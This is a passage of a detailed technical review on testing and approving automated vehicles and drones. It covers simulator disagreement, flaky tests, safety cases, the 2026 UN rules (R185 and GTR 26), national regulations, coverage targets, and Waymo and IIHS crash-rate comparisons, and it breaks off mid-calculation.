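Two accurate simulators would give the same result for the same test. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared results from two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Both were used to test PeVi, a driver assistance system that detects pedestrians and warns the driver but does not brake. The scene was deliberately simple, with a straight road and one pedestrian. An evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

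The search produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios. When the team ran each simulator's scenarios in the other, only 78 of PreScan's 229 failures (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 (90%) recurred in PreScan.

Most of the disagreement between the simulators came from movement rather than detection. Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The simulators also differed in timing. Pro-SiVIC sent data every 40 ms, but the program running PeVi missed about one message in five. The team therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times, used the most common result, and found that the lost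 messages did not affect it.

Engineers would also have looked for different causes of failure depending on which simulator they used. The PreScan results linked most failures to car speeds above 68 km/h, while the Pro-SiVIC results linked them to the pedestrian's direction and walking speed. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi failed in every scenario in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more. The experiment did not include a real car, so it cannot show which simulator was more accurate.

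A high rate of agreement can also mislead when most tests pass. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a simpler, faster one that either gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles or reduced the scene to two dimensions. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. But both simulators recorded a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

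For each system, the paper gives the share of the simple simulator's failures that recurred in the detailed one, and the share of the detailed simulator's failures that the simple one also found. The paper is inconsistent about which figures belong to which system, but all four lie between 6.5% and 25.4%. A program that labelled every scenario safe would have agreed with the detailed simulator more often than the simple simulator did.

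Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether the two simulators would agree on a scenario, and used the simple one only if agreement was likely. In the same amount of time, this search found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used the detailed simulator alone. But when the team reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the emergency braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed in the detailed one.

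Another approach is to run the same test in several simulators and combine the results. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two general-purpose simulators together predicted a lane-keeping network's failures on a digital twin (a virtual copy of a particular vehicle) better than either did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) points out that when testers run a separate search in each simulator and combine the results afterwards, each search may waste time refining tests that fail only in its own simulator.

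The share of real failures that engineers miss also depends on how they combine results from different simulators. Suppose two simulators each miss 20% of real failures, independently of each other. Engineers who investigate every failure that appears in either simulator miss 4% of real failures, while those who investigate only failures that appear in both miss 36%. But if neither simulator models spray from wet roads, both miss the failures that spray causes, and using the second simulator doesn't help find them.

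### A small car and its virtual copy

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model car, on an 11 m indoor track because real cars are expensive to crash. The researchers tested three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, on this car and on a virtual copy of the car and track. All three could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then altered the camera images during the drive, for example with blur, fog or noise. They tested 285 combinations of network, alteration and strength, each for one lap in the simulator and one on the real track.

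The networks failed in 197 of the simulated laps and 206 of the real ones, so the totals again looked similar. The result was equally severe in 58% of individual combinations, worse on the real track in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. In a separate analysis, 25 of 86 simulated passes (29%) were failures on the real track.

Adversarial images, by contrast, never produced worse results on the real track than in the simulator. Of the 36 combinations, 16 had worse results in the simulator. Stocco and colleagues suggest that natural noise in real images disrupts the attack. A developer who relied on the simulator would therefore have overestimated the danger from these attacks and underestimated the danger from blur.

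The team trained one version of each network on simulated images for the virtual car and another on real images for the physical car, so some of the differences in results may come from training rather than from the simulator. The team also tested only lane keeping, with a slow car on an empty track.

Better images would address only part of the mismatch. On unaltered images, steering angles had statistically similar distributions in the simulator and on the physical car, but positions on the track did not. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Possible causes include noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the wheels moving, which the simulator did not model.

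This also limits what developers can expect from world models and from neural reconstruction, which builds a virtual scene from recorded drives. Engineers can check the generated sensor data by running the perception software on a real recording and on the generated version of the same drive, then comparing the detections. If the software detects a cyclist at 50 m in the real images and at 70 m in the generated ones, the generated scene makes the cyclist too easy to detect. Engineers can't make this comparison once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, because there are no real images from its new position. Even perfect images would not correct errors in how the simulator models tyre grip or timing.

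Generated images can also help measure the gap. The physical Donkey Car could not record its position in the lane, so Stocco and colleagues took simulated images with known positions, used a generative network to make them look real, and trained a second network to estimate position from them. On real images, the second network's average error was 2.3 cm, or 4% of the track's width.

### When the same test passes and fails

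A flaky test gives different results when engineers repeat it without changing anything. Random elements in the driving software can cause this, and so can the simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel as possible sources. For example, if two programs exchange messages, a busy processor can delay a braking command until the next simulation step.

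Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate of 1% to 5%, depending on how a failure is defined. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found that 31.3% of scenarios were potentially flaky in the CARLA simulator but none were in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. They traced the variation in CARLA to its game engine, which shifted the vehicles' paths by centimetres. In a later study of the same two simulators, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6% of scenarios were flaky.

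A difference of a few centimetres rarely matters if the car passes a pedestrian at a distance of 3 m, but it can change the result if the car passes at 5 cm. Flaky tests may therefore be close to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The 2022 tool's dataset excludes them, which makes the remaining results more consistent but may remove some of the most informative cases.

Flakiness can also make a useless repair look successful. Suppose a test fails in 30% of runs, and an engineer responds to one failure with a software change that has no effect. The next run still has a 70% chance of passing. The engineer needs nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the fault again, because the chance that all nine pass is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. If the test fails in only 5% of runs, the engineer needs 59.

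Repeating simulator tests takes a lot of computing time, so Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. The classifiers' F1 scores were 85%, 82% and 96% in three test setups. Engineers could use such a classifier to decide which tests to repeat, but it would miss some flaky ones.

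### Assessing a simulator's credibility

Engineers assess whether a simulator is accurate enough for a particular claim, because no simulator is accurate for every purpose. They state the scope, compare the simulator's results with physical measurements within that scope, calculate the size of the errors, and list what the simulator cannot represent.

Suppose engineers want to check how well a simulator predicts braking on dry asphalt at up to 60 km/h. They make 20 real stops, and the car travels an average of 0.4 m farther before stopping than it does in the simulator, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the next real stop has a 95% chance of being between 0.7 m shorter and 1.5 m longer than the simulated one. Stopping 3 m short of a pedestrian in the simulator is therefore a clear pass, but stopping 1 m short is not, because the real car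 could travel 1.5 m farther. The 20 stops don't support either conclusion for wet roads, because they were all made on dry asphalt.

The measurements have to cover the whole scope because errors can cancel out in part of it. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² when the real car achieves 6.5 m/s², but also has a 0.2 s delay that the real car does not. The two errors cancel at 50 km/h, so the simulated stopping distance is correct, but at 100 km/h it is 5.6 m too short.

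Rules on such assessments already exist for driver assistance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has one annex on the credibility of virtual test tools and another on physical tests. For ADSs, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal of 10 June 2026 to amend the draft UN rules. The proposal would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations, and would clarify that the detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply when such tests are "conducted or required". A documented scope lets an assessor reject results from outside it, such as wet-road results from the simulator in the braking example, but does not by itself show that the simulator is accurate within that scope.

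### What track tests add

On a track, the real sensors, computers, brakes and tyres work together, so the results include errors that nobody thought to simulate. *Examples with special relevance for type approval*, from the industry standards body ASAM, warns that simplified models can deviate systematically from reality and describes proving-ground tests as key to validating them. It also describes these tests as a mandatory part of UNECE's approach, under which each system must pass a minimum set.

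Track data can also show why a car failed. Fremont and colleagues replayed the logs of their six unsafe runs and attributed one to perception, one to prediction and four to planning. In the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the planning failures, the car alternated between giving way to the pedestrian and driving on.

The main limit of track testing is the small number of tests engineers can run. At GoMentum, about eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day for around 25 runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the cases that pass in simulation would fail on the track, engineers would need about 300 track runs without a failure, or 12 half-days of driving after the set-up. They would have to choose those cases at random from the simulated passes, and the result would apply to only one scenario and one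 version of the software. A dummy on a straight rail also moves in fewer ways than a person, and engineers can't control the weather.

Engineers have to choose which simulated tests to repeat on a physical car. If they repeat only the failures, they won't find false passes, which are tests that the car passes in simulation but fails in reality. Stocco and colleagues looked for false passes by measuring how uncertain the driving network was during each simulated lap. They ran the network many times on the same image, with some of its neurons randomly switched off each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the 42 most uncertain of the 86 simulated passes would have saved about 13 hours of physical testing and found 21 of the 25 real failures. In the four it would have missed, the car left the track and could not return.

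## What authorities require and what developers report doing

Under most of the new rules for automated driving, the manufacturer presents a safety case arguing that the results of simulation, track tests and road driving together justify putting a vehicle into service. An authority then examines the argument.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case consists of claims about the vehicle, evidence for them and arguments that connect the two. The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed that a safety case report should describe the vehicles and their operation, and contain the safety analysis, the test results and evidence of how safety is managed. The report would also have to explain why the evidence is complete enough to support the claims.

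Suppose a manufacturer claims that its lane-keeping car poses no unreasonable risk on dry motorways at up to 60 km/h. One of the claims beneath this is that the car avoids every cut-in collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid. The evidence, with invented figures, might be:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 60,030 simulated cut-ins | The software avoids every collision that the modelled driver avoids | Whether the real brakes and sensors match the simulated ones |
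| 100 cut-ins on a test track | The real car stops within 0.5 m of the simulated position | Combinations of speed and gap that nobody tried on the track |
| 200,000 km on motorways | All the recorded cut-ins fall within the simulated ranges | Cut-ins too rare to occur in 200,000 km |

Each result affects how well the others support the claim. If the car stops up to 2 m later on the track than in the simulator, simulated passes with a margin of less than 2 m no longer support the claim. If the road recordings include a cut-in with a gap of 4 m and the smallest simulated gap was 5 m, the engineers have to run more simulations with smaller gaps. An assessor can look for such conflicts without repeating all 60,030 simulations.

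### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that countries that apply a UN Regulation are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals. A GTR is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into national law. The European Union, Japan and South Korea use UN Regulations, while the United States, China and Canada take part in the GTR system.

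R185 is not yet in force. Connected Automated Driving and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) both gave its expected start as about a month after the vote. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, opened a six-month objection period. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

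Both instruments cover systems that drive by themselves, whether or not they may ask a person to take over. R185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Other rules cover driver assistance.

The manufacturer has to run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from design until the vehicles leave service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, says this system needs periodic internal and external audits. An audit can reveal problems that would not appear in any test result, such as nobody being responsible for reporting faults found on the road to the simulation team.

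The performance requirements are mostly qualitative, and Sidley notes that the GTR sets no numerical thresholds. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects, must not cause collisions and must try to reduce the severity of those it cannot avoid. The general standard is the performance of a competent and careful human driver, and proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies that level. How the manufacturer determines it matters because, as the cut-in calculations showed, a slower-reacting driver model makes more crashes count as unpreventable.

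### Choosing scenarios and stating a coverage target

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells software for measuring test coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs of R185. Foretellix says the manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios from data, expert knowledge and random variation. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures of the system itself. For the cut-in, these could be a car merging with plenty of room, a car merging 11 m ahead, and a car merging just as the radar stops working.

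The manufacturer must then explain how it selected scenarios within the ODD and at its boundaries. The plan must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". For example, the manufacturer of a lane-keeping system might promise to test 95% of all pairs of conditions, plus every combination of three conditions that it identified as dangerous in its hazard analysis. The quoted paragraphs do not set either target.

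Assessors look at the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. The reliability of that figure depends on the evidence that the simulator is credible. Suppose a manufacturer lists 240 situations. Simulation covers 200, track tests add 10 that the simulator cannot reproduce, and road driving adds another 15, so combined coverage is 225, or 94%. If 60 of the 225 were tested only in simulation and the simulator proves unreliable for all 60, supported coverage falls to 165, or 69%.

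R185 also allows manufacturers to measure coverage by the behaviours the vehicle demonstrates as well as the scenarios testers present. This addresses the problem of a cautious car passing every lane-change scenario by staying in its lane.

Foretellix's conclusion that miles driven are not evidence under R185 goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which include real-world testing among the sources of evidence. Mileage alone would not satisfy the coverage requirement, but a manufacturer can still use it to estimate crash rates or find missing scenarios.

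Definitions also affect what the tests must cover. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that in May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Experts replied that an annex already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether the wider definition would oblige a car to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

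### Confirmatory tests

Authorities can use confirmatory tests as well as the manufacturer's results. In these tests, assessors choose some scenarios and check whether the vehicle behaves as claimed in the safety case. Under a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the choice depends on the driving function, its operational design domain (ODD) and the scenarios in the safety case. Assessors may use simulation for tests that the simulation tools can represent.

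A small number of tests can catch a badly wrong safety case but may miss a slightly wrong one. If a car would fail 5% of the scenarios that its manufacturer reports as passes, 20 randomly chosen tests have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding no failures. Assessors can improve their chances by choosing scenarios near the edge of the ODD or with a narrow safety margin, but the results then don't give a failure rate for the whole set.

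Some practical details are unsettled. The official guidance on both instruments will be considered for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). R185 could enter into force about two months earlier, so the first applicants may have only draft guidance. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that identified requirements in R185 with no matching assessment provision, and the reverse. Two authorities could fill these gaps differently and still have to recognise each other's approvals.

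In a paper for a meeting in October 2026, Japan raised a separate problem with end-to-end networks, writing that it is difficult to see how such a model reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes identifying these issues before considering whether they need amendments. If such a network has no intermediate outputs, the manufacturer cannot include separate evidence about perception and planning in its safety case and has to rely much more on tests of the complete system.

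### What manufacturers must report after release

Both UN instruments require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authority. The vehicles must also store data about automated driving in a standard format so that investigators can read it. The most serious events are "critical occurrences", and "significant occurrences" are a wider class.

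The thresholds determine how much the authority learns. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and self-driving companies in the United States, argues that the draft's thresholds are too broad. One threshold is an injury needing medical attention, which the Alliance says could include somebody buying a plaster at a pharmacy. Another is a vehicle having to be towed, which can happen to an automated car after minor damage to a sensor makes it undrivable. Higher thresholds would save manufacturers work, but the authority would not learn about minor collisions that could reveal a fault before it seriously injures anyone.

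Near misses could give earlier warning than crashes. The European Commission presented a test of several safety indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 study of human driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving better than time to collision did, with an area under the curve of 0.883 compared with 0.832. This means that a randomly chosen crash would score as more dangerous on the distance indicator than a randomly chosen moment of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

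The share of alarms that are correct could still be far below 88%. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of dangerous moments and 10% of normal ones, and one moment in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million moments, it would flag 80 dangerous ones and about 100,000 normal ones. Engineers could set a stricter threshold, but the indicator would then miss more dangerous moments. The results also come from human drivers, and an automated car may keep different distances.

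The United States already requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, independently of the UN rules. Under a standing order from NHTSA, they must report serious crashes within days and less serious ones monthly. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) sought approval to keep collecting these reports for three more years, with shorter reporting requirements focused on safety-critical information.

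### Approving a changed system

Manufacturers may change the software many times after approval. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies to vehicle software in general, requires them to have a software update management system that an authority audits. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects any function covered by a type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority whether the update requires an extension of the existing approval or a new one. An identification number for the approved software lets inspectors check which version a vehicle is running.

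Regulation No. 156 also covers the installation of updates. The manufacturer must protect the update against tampering, tell the user about it and make sure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle safe, for example by restoring the previous version. Meeting these requirements does not show that the new version drives better. Evidence about driving belongs in the safety case.

When a neural network is changed, the difficult step is determining which outputs are affected, since retraining can also alter those that were correct before. According to a UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining creates a new system version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and assess again. The document also states that regulated safety systems do not learn incrementally in the field.

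In October 2026, the Netherlands presented a proposal for an "AI management system", under which authorities would focus on overseeing a company's procedures for handling data, developing models, testing and controlling changes. One stated aim is to avoid approving each model update separately. This could bring corrections to vehicles sooner, but authorities would have less opportunity to catch an update that made something else worse.

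### Rules in Europe, the United States, Britain and China

The European Union had its own rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN vote. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 combines performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer. According to a recital, these requirements and tests are not enough on their own because the systems are so complex. Authorities therefore also assess the safety management system, the treatment of traffic scenarios and the results from virtual tools. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has also written technical guidance on scenario generation and coverage.

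The EU rules, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/481, limit registrations to 1,500 vehicles a year for each approved type, with an exception for automated parking. The limit restricts how many people an undiscovered fault can affect, but it also slows the collection of evidence. If each of the first 1,500 vehicles drives 100 miles a day, they cover 55 million miles in a year, a fifth of the 275 million that RAND calculated a test without a death would need.

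The EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for overall risk that manufacturers could consider. At 25 mph, that is about 2.7 times stricter than the death rate for human drivers in the US. Supporting it at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of testing without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new vehicle type would therefore have to support such a claim mainly with other evidence.

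In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be objective. The federal government has no safety standard specifically for automated driving systems. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries voting for a GTR are expected to start a national process for adopting it and must explain in writing if they cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text of GTR 26 into its regulations. NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until 31 July 2027.

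States decide whether a company may operate on their roads. California, for example, has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A different agency authorises paid passenger services. California can restrict where a robotaxi company operates, but its permits are not type approvals, and NHTSA remains responsible for the safety of the vehicle's design and for recalls.

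Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The government authorises a vehicle for self-driving and holds a named company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how it drives. If a car repeatedly runs red lights, the government can pursue that company without treating a passenger as the driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

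China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day that the UN opened its objection period. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, if the car cannot continue or a person fails to take over, the car should be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside, or at least stop within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. China's representative said at a UN meeting that the national rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the remarks.

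| Jurisdiction | Decision before the vehicle enters service | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries applying R185 | An authority approves the type | Objection period runs until late January 2027 |
| European Union | A national authority approves the type under EU rules | In force, with the annual limit |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and some states require permits | No federal safety standard specific to automated driving |
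| Britain | The government authorises the vehicle for self-driving | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | The government approves the model | Standard applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |

### How authorities assess drones

Drone rules depend more on the risk of the operation than on scenario coverage. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified some delivery drones through durability and reliability tests. The applicant must fly the complete drone for a set number of hours without a crash, a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside a planned recovery area. The flights must cover the conditions the applicant wants approved, including distance, payload, temperature, wind and the number of drones per pilot.

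This method tests the drone as a whole, so it works equally well for conventional code and neural networks. Flying 3,000 hours without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the drone fails less than about once per 1,000 hours. But it is weak evidence against a rare failure that occurs only when, for example, the sun is low and the landing pad is wet. The FAA also requires separate tests of probable failures, such as the loss of a radio link or motor, which might not happen by chance in 3,000 hours.

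In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Instead of applying for a type certificate, a manufacturer would declare that its drone met technical standards the FAA had accepted. This would bring drone approval closer to American practice for cars, although the FAA would still have to accept the declaration. The operating company, rather than an individual pilot, would be mainly responsible for each flight.

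The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights that are too risky for the simplest category but do not need full certification. An operator works through it as follows:

1. Rate the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the population density.
2. Lower that rating for measures that reduce harm, such as a parachute.
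3. Rate the risk of meeting other aircraft.
4. Combine the two ratings into a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator needs.

For example, version 2.5 of the method gives a ground risk of 6 to a delivery drone 2.5 m across that flies at up to 35 m/s over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. A parachute of medium reliability lowers this to 5, and if the risk of meeting other aircraft is low, the operation is at level IV. The model behind the method links this level to about one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours. An operator relying on flight tests alone would need the 30,000 failure-free hours calculated earlier.

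If the same drone, with the same software, flies over countryside with 300 people per square kilometre, the operation drops to level III and the target eases to one loss in 1,000 hours, so 3,000 hours are enough. A drone operator can choose a safer route instead of collecting more evidence, which is much like narrowing a car's ODD.

### What developers say they do

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. In one test, it reconstructs serious human crashes in simulation and replaces one of the drivers with its software. It then compares the result with that of a model of an unimpaired human who always watches the road. In results published in 2022, Waymo's software avoided 12 of 16 simulated collisions that another road user had started, while the human model avoided 10. The model is a stricter benchmark than an average driver, but a difference of two crashes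 is too small to show which is better overall. Since then, Waymo has described a wider set of release criteria that also includes predicted collision risk, traffic rules, cybersecurity and experience in service.

For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems: Where Are We and Where Should We Go?* (2022), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers at 10 self-driving companies and surveyed 100 people who had worked on such systems. The developers wanted help with finding unexpected scenarios, speeding up tests, building complex scenarios and labelling data. Lou and colleagues recommended more research on reducing the number of simulated tests, because running them all takes so long.

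Academic tools address some of these needs through guided search, which looks for unexpected failures, and surrogate models, which reduce the number of full simulations. But a company with thousands of recorded scenarios may gain more from a reliable way to choose 500 of them for a nightly regression test than from another method that generates 10,000 new ones. Research experiments also often use Apollo or a small steering network, so a company has to do considerable work to find out whether a method helps with its own software.

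Robotics developers report similar obstacles. Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed 82 of them for *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* (2021). The difficulties included the gap between simulation and reality, unreliable simulators, results that are hard to reproduce, and the cost of building environments and running tests. A drone company that cannot reproduce its results will struggle to use evolutionary search, because the search may keep a scenario that scored well only by chance.

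The new rules may influence which methods companies adopt. The paragraphs on coverage that Foretellix quotes concern driving situations, demonstrated behaviours and performance, so a manufacturer benefits directly from measuring those. The paragraphs do not mention neuron coverage, which correlates weakly with faults, so an assessor would have little reason to accept it as a substitute.

### Should manufacturers set their own coverage targets?

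One argument for letting manufacturers set their own targets is that systems vary too much for a single list of situations to suit them all. A motorway lorry never meets a roundabout, while an urban robotaxi may meet hundreds a day. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the draft GTR's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements. A fixed public list would also tempt engineers to tune the software to the listed tests, so a car could pass every cut-in at 11 m and still fail at 12 m.

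There is also no agreed scale for setting a common target. The 100 simulated drone landings discussed earlier covered 98% of the pairs of conditions but only 55% of the triples. A rule that demanded "95% coverage" would mean little unless it also specified the conditions, the steps between values and the number of conditions to combine. But a rule that detailed could become outdated when researchers discover a hazard it omits, such as spray that hides a cyclist from lidar.

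The same example supports the opposite view, because a manufacturer that chooses both the measure and the target can choose a measure on which it has already met the target. It could report 98% for pairs and leave out the triples. An authority may lack the staff or data to challenge this, especially if the manufacturer knows the system far better than anyone else. Approval by the most lenient authority would then be valid in other countries that apply R185.

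The Alliance, an industry group, complains that the draft GTR gives no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing could have no defined end. It also objects that the simulation requirements, some of which cover the qualifications of individual staff, are too prescriptive. These complaints are compatible, since a company can want a clear standard and freedom in how to meet it. But for rare failures, researchers do not yet know what that standard should be.

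Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, also wants clear and enforceable standards, but for a different reason. According to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*, the organisation's director of safety advocacy, William Wallace, argues that authorities should evaluate automated systems as drivers, not just as vehicle features. Human drivers have to pass a test set by someone else. The comparison is limited because a driving test covers only a few situations and relies on the candidate's general ability to handle the rest, which a network that passes the same test may lack.

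As a compromise, authorities could set a minimum and manufacturers could add targets for their own ODD. The minimum could include situations that every car in a given environment will meet, such as a pedestrian crossing at night in the rain. Assessors could vary the exact values so that engineers cannot tune the software to them. For the remaining situations, the manufacturer could register its measure and target before testing, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. It would have to justify any later change, such as replacing triples with pairs.

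R185 permits much of this, because assessors can question the manufacturer's choice of metrics and reject a case with insufficient coverage, but it does not yet make different manufacturers' percentages comparable. Work on the next amendments is under way, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for the final drafts. By then, authorities should have seen several safety cases and could compare the coverage each manufacturer claimed with the faults that appeared in service.

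## What crash and fleet data show after deployment

Once vehicles are in service, analysts can check the safety case against crash records from the roads where the vehicles drive. They need the number of crashes and the distance driven to calculate a crash rate, and the rate for human drivers on similar roads to judge it. The available records have gaps in all three kinds of data.

### The main records

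The main American record is the crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle has to be towed. It reports other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it reports only crashes in which its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

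Before June 2025, companies had to report contact of almost any kind, so a later fall in reports does not mean there were fewer crashes. The order does not require companies to report mileage, and they can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was inside its ODD. An outside engineer would need all three to trace a fault.

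California long required companies that test with a safety driver to report disengagements, when the automation switches off or the driver takes over. New rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), focus instead on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and require data on miles driven. The state is phasing in some of these rules.

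Insurance claims provide a record that does not depend on police reports. American rules require the pilot of a small drone to report an accident to the Federal Aviation Administration within 10 days if it causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The pilot need not report a drone that falls into an empty field. British accident investigators publish accounts of individual drone accidents. These can explain how a drone failed, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of hours flown.

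### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had on ordinary streets, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The percentages below are Waymo's. The counts are calculated from its published totals, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

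| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, at 48%, with 88 crashes compared with an expected 169.

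These figures come from the company itself. Its researchers published a peer-reviewed version based on 56.7 million miles (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions (interval 87% to 99%) and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries (interval 39% to 99%). The second interval was much wider because few serious crashes had occurred.

The serious-injury figure is also uncertain because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time. Only three cases are confirmed, so if three unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

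### An independent rate and its confidence interval

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. Their study, a preprint submitted to a journal, covers 2021 to 2024. They read the crash accounts filed with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. By this standard, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 900,509 in 221,992 million miles, excluding motorways. The ratio of the two rates is:

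(64 / 49.957) / (900,509 / 221,992) = 1.281 / 4.057 = 0.316

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. If crashes occur independently, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm depends only on the two counts:

√(1/64 + 1/900,509) = 0.125

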